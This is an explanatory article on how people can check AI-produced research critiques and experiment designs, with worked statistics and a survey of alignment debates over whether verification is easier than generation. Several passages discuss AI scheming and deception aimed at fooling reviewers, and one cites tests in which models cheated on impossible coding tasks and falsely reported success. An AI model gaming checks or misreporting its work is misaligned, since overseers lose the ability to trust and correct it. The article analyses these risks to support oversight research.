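# Checking AI help with open-ended research: critique and experiment design

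## What it means to check a critique or an experiment design

AI systems now criticise research papers, arguments and proposals, and they plan experiments. This work seldom has an answer key. Nobody has a list of the flaws in a new study, for example, or knows the best way to follow it up. People who use AI for such work therefore have to judge the output in other ways, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it.

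Suppose a researcher has drafted a study of a reading app. Pupils at six schools used the app for a term and pupils at six other schools did not. The study included twenty pupils from each school, and the app group scored 4.1 points higher on a reading test, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. She gives the draft and the data to an AI system, which returns five criticisms and a plan for a follow-up experiment.

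| Criticism | What she has to find out before acting on it |
|---|---|
| The draft gives the pupils' mean age as 9.4, but the data file gives 9.2. | Whether the number is wrong. Recomputing it takes a minute. |
| The analysis treats 240 pupils as independent, although whole schools, not single pupils, received the app. | Whether the result survives an analysis that allows for pupils at one school resembling one another. She needs the statistics, or a colleague who has them. |
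| The draft does not cite an earlier trial of a similar app, which found no effect. | Whether the trial exists, whether it found that, and whether its app and pupils were similar enough to matter. |
| The reading test resembles the app's exercises, so pupils may only have practised for the test. | How close the two are, and how much of the gain practice could explain. Reading both gives her an opinion; a different test would give her a measurement. |
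| The discussion overstates how effective the app is. | What the criticism means. Overstated compared with what? |

The plan is to assign forty schools at random, half to the app and half to equal time with printed books, and to test reading with a test unrelated to the app. She has to find out whether forty schools are enough, whether printed books are the comparison she cares about, and whether any likely result would change what she believes.

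### The basic terms

A *criticism* is a claim that one specific thing in a piece of research is wrong, missing or weak, and a *critique* is a set of criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, uses almost the same unit under the name "review item". An *experiment design* is a plan for what to vary, measure, compare and control to answer a stated question.

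*Verification*, or checking, means finding out by any method whether an output is correct or good enough to act on. Recomputing a mean counts, and so does asking a colleague. *Ground truth* is the standard against which someone scores an output or a judgement: a known error, a measured result, or an agreed expert verdict. This standard is often less authoritative than its name suggests. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) cautions against treating published literature as ground truth, especially in biology and medicine. It uses three verdicts instead of two, because a forced choice between "support" and "refute" misclassifies claims on which the evidence is incomplete or in conflict. The same caution applies to the criticism about the earlier trial, since finding no effect in that trial does not by itself refute the new study.

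Some criticisms are too vague to check against evidence. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) screens predictions for its benchmark with a test that is also useful for criticisms, which is whether a third party could decide yes or no without guessing. A claim that relies on words such as "better", "strong" or "effective" fails this test unless it includes a measurable criterion. The complaint about overstatement fails too, but the researcher can get something to check by asking the AI system which sentence goes too far and what the data would support.

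*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for economists who use AI to help with proofs, offers a sensible rule, which is to investigate an AI's objections before accepting or rejecting them. The economist has one model raise objections to a proof, then sorts them, acts on the valid ones and writes down why the others fail. The checks that take the least effort come first, so that little work goes into a claim that fails early.

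### Correct, important, complete

People often run three questions together when they ask whether a critique is good. Is each criticism correct? Does it matter? Is anything missing?

Both criticisms are correct, but the one about the mean age hardly matters, while the one about schools could invalidate the study's conclusion. Statisticians correct for grouped data with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils per school and ρ measures how alike pupils at the same school are. With *m* = 20 and a plausible ρ of 0.15, the design effect is 3.85. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that number, which raises it from 2.5 points to about 5, so a gain of 4.1 points is no longer distinguishable from zero.

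Kim and colleagues built this separation into their ratings. Their experts first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the issue existed in the paper and was clearly stated. They then rated only the correct criticisms for significance, on three levels. If a correct criticism was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

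Completeness needs a different kind of check, because examining the five criticisms in a critique won't reveal one that is missing. Suppose the study began with fourteen schools, but two of the app schools gave up after three weeks and the researcher left them out. If those schools quit because the app was not working, the results from the remaining schools make the app look better than it is. The critique doesn't mention this, so even if all five criticisms are sound, she would still publish a misleading result.

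The same questions apply to the plan. It is correct if the comparison would answer the research question. If the standard deviation of the scores is 10 points and the other assumptions hold, forty schools give about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.9 points. Forty schools are therefore adequate if the true gain is near four points, but too few if it is two. Importance depends on what she would do with each possible result. Like a critique, a plan can be correct in everything it covers and still omit something, such as a rule for schools that drop out.

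### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much checking can establish depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task*, such as judging what a paper's findings imply for its field, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. For example, people can say whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to state the rule they follow.

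A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not just noisy. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with the example of judging from test results whether an advanced AI system would behave safely once in use. Researchers can't safely deploy a system that might be dangerous to see what it does, so they measure a *proxy*, such as performance on a set of honesty tests, that stands in for what they care about. They must then judge how much they can learn from the proxy. Griffin (2026) suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that this lack of safe feedback from outcomes is part of what makes a task fuzzy.

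Adding reviewers helps when their judgments are noisy but makes the result worse when they are systematically wrong. If eleven reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a design correctly, independently of one another, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the design has the kind of flaw people tend to overlook, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have made the wrong answer seem more certain.

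Most research mixes these kinds of task. Writing the code for an experiment looks crisp, but the programmer also chooses what to log, which cases to drop and what to plot. Testing whether the code runs does not check those choices.

### Standards, from strongest to weakest

In their survey of AI research agents, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the available checks by two criteria: whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Their ladder runs from proof-checking software down to a model's opinion of its own work. Known errors and rubrics have no rung of their own on it, but much of the research on AI critiques and plans relies on them, and they fit best between measurement and opinion. That gives seven standards:

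1. **Formal proof.** A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so acceptance guarantees the formal statement, though not that the statement captures what its author meant.
2. **Executable test.** Someone runs the code on chosen inputs, and a pass establishes how it behaves on those inputs.
3. **Measured result.** Someone carries out the experiment and records what happened, which leaves open why it happened.
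4. **Known error.** Someone takes a paper with a flaw that is already on record, or plants one, and sees whether the critique identifies it.
5. **Rubric.** Graders mark the output against a list of specific criteria, and the grade is only as good as the list.
6. **Expert opinion.** A specialist reads the output and judges it, which works for almost any question but brings in disagreement and shared blind spots.
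7. **Another model's opinion.** A language model acts as the judge, at little cost, but it may share the first model's errors or favour a long and confident answer.

The order of these standards is rough towards the bottom, where a careful expert's judgment is worth more than a careless rubric. It also doesn't show how widely each standard applies. Formal proof is the strongest, but it can't be used to decide whether printed books are the right comparison for a reading app.

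A single criticism may need several of these standards. Kim and colleagues reproduce an AI reviewer's criticism of a paper on simulating the motion of molecules. The paper's method repeatedly solves a matrix equation, and the AI reviewer objected that the code had no safeguard for nearly singular matrices, in which some rows are almost combinations of others and the solution becomes unstable. Reading the code is enough to confirm that the safeguard is missing, and running it on a singular matrix shows whether it fails, as the AI reviewer reported. Finding out whether the paper's own simulations ever came close to that condition requires measurement, and deciding whether the omission is "a material reproducibility risk", as the AI reviewer called it, requires expert judgment. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of an output tends to lend credibility to the unchecked parts.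 Here, a demonstrated crash could make readers more willing to accept the claim about reproducibility without checking it.

### Measuring critics and raters

Two numbers describe how well a critique picks out flaws:

precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws

Suppose four of the five criticisms of the reading study hold up and the draft has six real flaws: those four, the omitted schools, and one that nobody has noticed. Precision is then 4/5, or 80%, and recall is 4/6, or 67%. The researcher can work out precision by checking the five criticisms, but recall requires a full list of the flaws, which she doesn't have. This is why studies of recall usually use known errors. Neither measure is weighted by importance, so a wrong mean age counts as much as a ruinous mistake in the analysis. Capping the number of criticisms can also lower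 recall. Kim and colleagues allowed their AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8.

When experts supply the verdicts, the next thing to know is whether they agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

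kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here are invented verdicts from two raters on 100 criticisms:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: correct** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **Rater A: incorrect** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 83 + 3 = 86 criticisms, so observed agreement is 0.86. Each rater says "correct" 90% of the time, so by chance they would both say "correct" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both say "incorrect" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. If each rater had called half of the criticisms correct, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

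Real ratings of AI and human criticisms look much like the invented table. Kim and colleagues had two experts separately rate 908 criticisms and found 85.8% agreement about correctness, but a kappa of only 0.28. They prefer Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less affected when most verdicts are the same. AC1 is 0.82 for their data and 0.83 for the table above. Both statistics are accurate, but they measure different things. The raters in the table seldom disagree, but they both rejected only three of the 17 criticisms that at least one of them rejected, which matters more to someone who wants to know which criticisms to ignore.

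### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

AI systems produce critiques and plans faster than people can check them. The AAAI-26 conference ran AI reviews on all 22,977 main-track submissions, and Kim and colleagues note that the pool of qualified human reviewers is not growing nearly as fast as submissions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and experiments per experimenter were at their highest since its records began in January 2025. People still judged which results to pursue. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

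Some laboratories also plan to automate safety research, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also do safety and alignment work. Anthropic's announcement *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace, but describes the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging" to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the experiments behind the announcement in full in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The experiments cover only failures that public benchmarks can already score.

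Even people who favour automation see the difficulty outside that area. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and reports little progress on such tasks after much of a year's work at Anthropic. He is still optimistic, partly because he expects researchers to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does. Bowkis and colleagues, however, expect its errors to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

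## Arguments over whether checking research is easier than doing it

Leike's expectation that people will be able to follow an automated researcher's work goes back to an argument that he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made in 2022. It runs as follows:

1. Recognising good work is easier than producing it.
2. This holds for academic research, including alignment research.
3. People can therefore supervise AI researchers by leaving the production to them and spending their own time on evaluation.

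### The optimistic case

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike gives examples of checking being easier than doing, from formal problems in computer science to sport and shopping. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His research example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that once sent the same papers to two committees. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

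Chance could account for much of that agreement. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they will agree 62.5% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.39. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may not be a good one. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

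In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) extends the claim to academic research in general and explains how AI could help. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a second AI system identifies the line and an input that makes the program fail, a person can quickly confirm the bug. He imagines building this up in levels, with people using assistants they can already check to evaluate work they could not check alone.

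Christiano makes a broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano calls verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. In theoretical computer science, for example, he thinks a mediocre specialist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. He attaches conditions to some of his other examples, saying that software is easier to judge than to write if you can run it, get clear explanations and see good tests, and that judging a machine-learning paper often takes more data than the paper contains.

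Leike also argues that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. But one participant in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 online discussion of Leike's plan, argued that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily, as they often have in the history of philosophy and cryptography. If that is right, many bad proposals would find supporters along with the good ones.

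Leike also grants some exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He leaves open whether checking code is easier than writing it when the code might contain an attack and nobody may run it until it has been reviewed. In that case, rewriting the code could take less effort than finding the hidden flaw.

### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has argued with Christiano about this for years, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from a biased sample. People with this intuition often think of problems in NP, roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid is hard, but checking a completed one is quick. Such problems are in NP because their solutions are easy to check, so they aren't evidence that checking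 is easier than doing in general.

His counterexample is a pair of tasks:

- Produce a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running.
- Verify that a given program halts.

Checking can be harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a number and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

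Christiano replies that a checker doesn't have to handle every program. If someone sends him one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one, he can't tell whether it halts, so he sends it back and asks for another. The producer can also supply evidence, which the newsletter Computer Things says could be a number of steps, *N*. The checker runs the program for *N* steps and sees whether it has stopped. There is no equivalent for a program that runs for ever, because however long the checker waits, the program might stop later.

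Christiano's reply works well for single criticisms. The researcher with the reading-app study can rerun the calculation behind the criticism about schools, and she can send back the vague complaint about overstatement. But if she rejected everything she couldn't verify, she would have to drop the criticism about practice on similar exercises, which may be the most damaging of the five, because only a new test could show how much of the gain comes from that practice. Such a policy raises precision and lowers recall. In the 2022 discussion, Leike considers this a good trade for alignment proposals, since an AI system can always produce more of them, but it is a worse trade for critiques, because asking again may only bring more of the flaws that are easy to confirm.

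The reply doesn't work for a critique that finds nothing wrong. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one critic describes asking an AI system whether a paper lacks any key idea. He can usually check the answer if it names a missing idea, but not if it says the paper looks good. Checking a named flaw is like checking that a program halts in *N* steps, while checking that a paper has no flaws is like checking that a program never halts.

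Experiment designs are harder to check than criticisms for the same reason. Accepting a design means accepting that *no* overlooked factor would spoil the comparison. The researcher can reject a plan whose statistics she doesn't understand, but the plan for forty schools is clear and still lacks a rule for schools that drop out. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), argues that outputs the reviewer is unsure about do little harm, because she can ask for an explanation, and that the dangerous outputs are those she feels sure about but gets wrong.

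Christiano would apply his principle again to finding flaws in the plan. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but easy to confirm a correct report of one, so a second AI system can attack the plan and the researcher can judge the attacks. Wentworth answers that someone who wants to deceive will look for flaws that fool the checker even with this help, and that people wouldn't notice when the deception succeeded. Christiano thinks people could look for successful deceptions in areas where the truth eventually comes out. He had studied entries from a contest for code with concealed malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. This doesn't show how often a second AI system would find such flaws.

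### Easier is not the same as easy

Wentworth makes a more general case against delegation in the 2024 essay. He expects that most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he never noticed. One example is a desk and screen that give him a sore neck for reasons that take some effort to work out. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see, and he expects AI systems that do alignment research for people to leave similar unnoticed faults in it.

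He also gives the example of a biology paper reporting that a certain protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or suspicious statistics, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is right.

Several commenters object that Wentworth has changed the claim. Christiano's side holds that verification is *easier than generation*, and an imperfect fridge is still far easier to judge than to build. They are right about the comparison, but it isn't enough for supervision, because the supervisor also has to be accurate. Wentworth replies that a single property can block the whole plan if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. He suggests strategic deception as a candidate.

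### Selecting for work that looks good

Developers train AI systems on people's judgments, which changes what the systems produce. The argument so far has not accounted for this. Wentworth noted in the 2022 discussion that rewarding proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

He supports this with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some look like good alignment proposals, but far fewer of those should be good, because being good is an extra and complicated condition. Another participant gave illustrative figures. If 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a random promising document has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. After an expert has thought for five years, perhaps only 2¹⁵⁰ would still look promising, but almost all of those would be wrong.

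Christiano points out that this counting argument would also rule out human proposals, and that its conclusion is the same however good the reviewer is. He expects fooling people to be easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he thinks good work soon becomes the easier way to pass when the review is long and informed critics point out holes. The argument also assumes that proposals are drawn at random from the persuasive documents, which is not how people or trained models produce them. Wentworth replies that people have some insight into how they reached their own proposals, and that a person would find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system might reason so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a readable argument than to actually reason that way.

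Leike concedes that unaided people probably could not reliably reject every bad proposal. He rests his hopes on the weaker claim that people *with AI assistance* can evaluate research better than they can produce it. Wentworth's mechanism also has some support, since experiments have found that training for approval can make errors harder to spot.

### Which kinds of research are easiest to evaluate

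The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that the answer depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear numerical measure improved. | Lowering the rate at which a model flatters users |
| Normal science | They ask whether an experiment was well done, what explains the result and what to test next. | Testing whether training on insecure code changes a model's other behaviour |
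| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it. | Describing how a future system might become dangerous |

Research automation has advanced furthest on problems where progress is measured by a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one and outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's later work on ten alignment failures relied on public benchmarks for its scores.

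Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science, because scientists have a long record of settling disputes. He credits experiments that keep testing ideas against new data, and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress is slower where these are weak, as in economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. Conceptual research has neither, and philosophers and political theorists disagree for centuries.

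His categories concern how people can evaluate work, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it.

The commenter who couldn't verify "looks good" thinks this division underrates the thinking inside normal science. He had found two estimates of how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, one of about a millisecond and one of about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thinks one team had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, and someone had to think of that. Carlsmith agrees that finding such an explanation takes conceptual thinking, but says scientists can test it once an AI system proposes it. The commenter then asks how anyone would know that the system wasn't missing many other explanations. Carlsmith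 answers that this difficulty affects every science, so companies will have commercial reasons to work on it. That makes a solution more likely, but people who rely on the system before one is found still won't know what it has missed.

Carlsmith counts work as conceptual when no test is available *before people have to judge it*. A plan for a five-minute computer experiment is easy to evaluate because someone can run it. The forty-school trial would take a term and a lot of money, so when the researcher decides whether to go ahead, she has little to rely on except thought and argument, even though her field is empirical.

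She could also look at where the plan came from. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, a reader can work through the physics, or can consider the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. People usually combine the two. For example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent one so consistent. If the suspect were far cleverer, the detective would have less reason to believe it.

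Researchers have good evidence that most of their human colleagues are trying to do the job properly, but less evidence that AI systems are. Carlsmith suggests gathering more evidence about AI systems by experiment. For instance, researchers could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't mark.

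### Errors that nobody intends

Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this but still expect supervision to fail. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. Its main product is an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next system is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even assuming that the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

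Human research contains errors too, so the argument that AI research is harder to check depends on its errors being harder to find. Wentworth gives one reason they might be, which is that training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Another argument is that AI will make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later on, AI solutions may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all.

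The volume of papers adds to the difficulty of checking. Suppose a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 20 to check properly. Checking is fifty times faster, but if agents produce fifty papers a week, checking them all takes 25 full-time reviewers. Reviewers with less time will catch fewer errors. Agents that share training data and weights may also repeat one another's mistakes. Researchers have measured how much AI reviewers overlap.

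Some current failures are easy to see. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models will pass off bad work as good, but the argument's claim that reviewers would miss it is a prediction.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

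An assessment can also go wrong even when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next system is not scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but much weaker if they all rely on one unproven theory of how AI systems behave.

They give no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that before reading anything, a researcher puts the probability of scheming at 50%. Each paper reports a test that gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the system is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. One reassuring result therefore halves the odds of scheming. If the ten tests are independent, the odds fall to

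(0.4 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same theory, which has a 90% chance of being true. If it is false, the tests can't detect scheming, and a scheming system gets reassuring results 80% of the time, just like a safe one. The odds of scheming after ten reassuring results are then

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

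which is a probability of about 9.2%, over ninety times as high.

| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if independent | Probability if all share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

More papers of the same kind hardly help, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the chance that the theory is false. Ninety more papers that relied on the theory would lower the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%, while one equally informative test that didn't rely on it would lower the risk to 4.8%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong.

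One objection is that researchers will know AI work is unreliable and give it less weight, so it will waste effort rather than create false confidence. But in the same example, if the researcher treats each paper as dividing the odds by only 1.2, ten papers leave her at about 14%, which is suitably cautious, and fifty take her to 0.01%. Discounting each paper delays the error, but to avoid it she has to know what the papers have in common.

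### Two remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people judge badly. One is *generalisation*, which means training agents on related tasks that people can mark and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, researchers who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent becomes good at predicting a poor measure. Researchers also can't tell directly whether the skill has carried over, because that would require marking the experiment designs. They would need a theory that predicts when skills transfer, or a better way to judge the designs.

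The other is *scalable oversight*, a family of methods meant to let people judge AI outputs they couldn't judge well unaided. Most of these methods split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue and a person decides a single disputed point. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting helps as long as these judgments are easier than answering the original question, and Bowkis and colleagues think nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

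Putting the answers back together is a separate problem. Debate suits arguments in which each step follows from the last, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers. The authors know of no satisfactory way to do this.

### Training AI on research that nobody knows how to do

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful about generalisation in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He responds to the "garbage in, garbage out" objection that if people don't know how to do the research, an AI system trained on their judgments will repeat their confusions.

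Clymer replies that graders need to recognise when an agent is improving its beliefs, but don't need to know the answers themselves. They therefore score things like how the agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then research and debate a hard question and report a joint answer.

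He sets a modest standard, under which the agents may be biased or sometimes flatter their users as long as they reach better conclusions than people would have. He openly states the main condition, that the agents must make an honest effort from the start and keep doing so as the work gets harder. An agent that only seeks approval would look the same in training.

One commenter thinks Clymer has misread the complaint, which is about work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The commenter already finds that correcting an AI's mathematics can take longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer answers that agents trained to look for such flaws will find them, to the extent that people can identify the subtle mistakes the agents make. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can identify such mistakes.

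Clymer proposes that developers withhold everything published after 2020 from an agent's training, then test whether it can forecast later events and make the main discoveries of the following years. Success would be good evidence of the agent's ability in fields where experiments have since settled the questions. In alignment research, where experiments have settled fewer questions, an agent could also score well by making the same mistakes as the researchers whose papers are used to grade it.

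## Features of a task that make an output easy or hard to check

Within one project, some outputs are far easier to check than others. The researcher with the reading-app study can confirm in a minute that a mean age is wrong, but she could study her plan for a month and still miss a flaw. Seven features of a task explain much of the difference.

### How soon a result settles the matter

A result settles a claim if it would come out differently depending on whether the claim is true. When such a result exists, how hard the claim is to check depends on the time and money needed to get it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei's essay on which tasks AI can learn, gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is good for people in general. Experiment designs are also often much quicker to propose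 than to test. The plan for forty schools might take an hour to write, but testing it would take a term.

The cost of checking also affects which work people give to AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. They expect the cost of producing work to keep falling, while the cost of checking it still depends on human time and slow feedback.

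However, an output can still be checked when checking is slow and expensive. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an online essay, compares sorting tasks into "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the essay expects AI to take over tasks that are hard to verify only because checking is expensive much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. This seems right, since a developer with enough money can pay for results and train on them.

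A result can also leave its explanation untested. The forty-school trial would show whether the app group scored higher than the book group, but not why. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in AI systems that run chemistry experiments. An instrument can confirm that a reaction took place, but nothing in the laboratory will reveal whether the system invented its explanation of the reaction.

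### One flaw or no flaws

A criticism of an experiment's design is usually a *local* claim, meaning that it concerns one thing a reader can find, such as a missing control. The claim that the design is sound is *global*, meaning that it covers everything of some kind, in this case every possible fatal flaw. The researcher can therefore check a criticism directly, but no single check can prove that her plan is sound.

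Passing checks makes a plan more likely to be sound, but how much more likely depends on which flaws the checks would have caught. Suppose 40% of plans have a fatal flaw, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it. If three reviewers work independently and find nothing, the probability of a fatal flaw falls to about 8%. If all three would miss the same half of the flaws, it falls only to 25%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't lower it further.

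Global claims are even harder to check when the output is large. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, has a 36.6% chance of finishing without an error. The same applies to a plan with 100 decisions, although most of the errors in it would not be fatal.

Some criticisms are also global. "The draft does not cite this trial" is about one draft, so a text search is enough to check it, but "no earlier study has used a comparable test" is about the whole literature. Designs also contain local claims, such as that forty schools give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.9 points, which the researcher can recalculate.

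### Evidence that a reader can look up

A criticism is easier to check if it names a passage, a line of code or a source that the reader can find, because the reader doesn't have to search for the evidence. The papers that Kim and colleagues used averaged 8,820 words, and the median paper came with 18 code files. Their AI reviewers attached quotations from the text, the code or outside sources to each criticism and explained how each quotation supported it.

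Looking up a quotation shows that the evidence exists, but not that the conclusion follows from it. In the criticism about nearly singular matrices, the AI reviewer quoted a warning about errors with unsuitable matrices from the documentation of SciPy, the software library that the paper's code relied on. A reader can confirm the quotation in seconds, but the warning describes what can go wrong in general and doesn't show that anything went wrong in the paper's simulations. Ding and colleagues give a medical example, in which an AI system points to a real shadow on a chest X-ray but reaches the wrong diagnosis.

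### Whether checking takes the same knowledge as producing

Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed one, because they only need to know the rules. But to judge the criticism that she should not treat 240 pupils as independent, the researcher needs to know much the same statistics as someone would need to come up with it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this difference with language models. They took 37 models and nine sets of problems with known answers. One model solved a problem, then a verifier, which could be the same model or another one, read the problem and the answer and judged whether the answer was correct. They measured how much the verifier helped by its *verifier gain*:

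verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model solves half of its problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 percentage points over the model's 50%. If the verifier also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, the gain would be zero.

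Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about general knowledge, social science or natural science. Lu and colleagues conclude that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. The product of two matrices can be checked with much less work than repeating the multiplication, although Lu and colleagues say there is no shortcut. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector usually exposes a wrong product after a few tries. So a task that looks as hard to check as to do may have an easier check that no one has found yet.

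In the study, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier of a different model family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. This is a reason not to rely on a system to find flaws in an experiment plan it wrote. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and every question had a definite answer, so the contrast between kinds of task is more likely to hold for research than the sizes of the gains are.

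### Whether the task splits into parts

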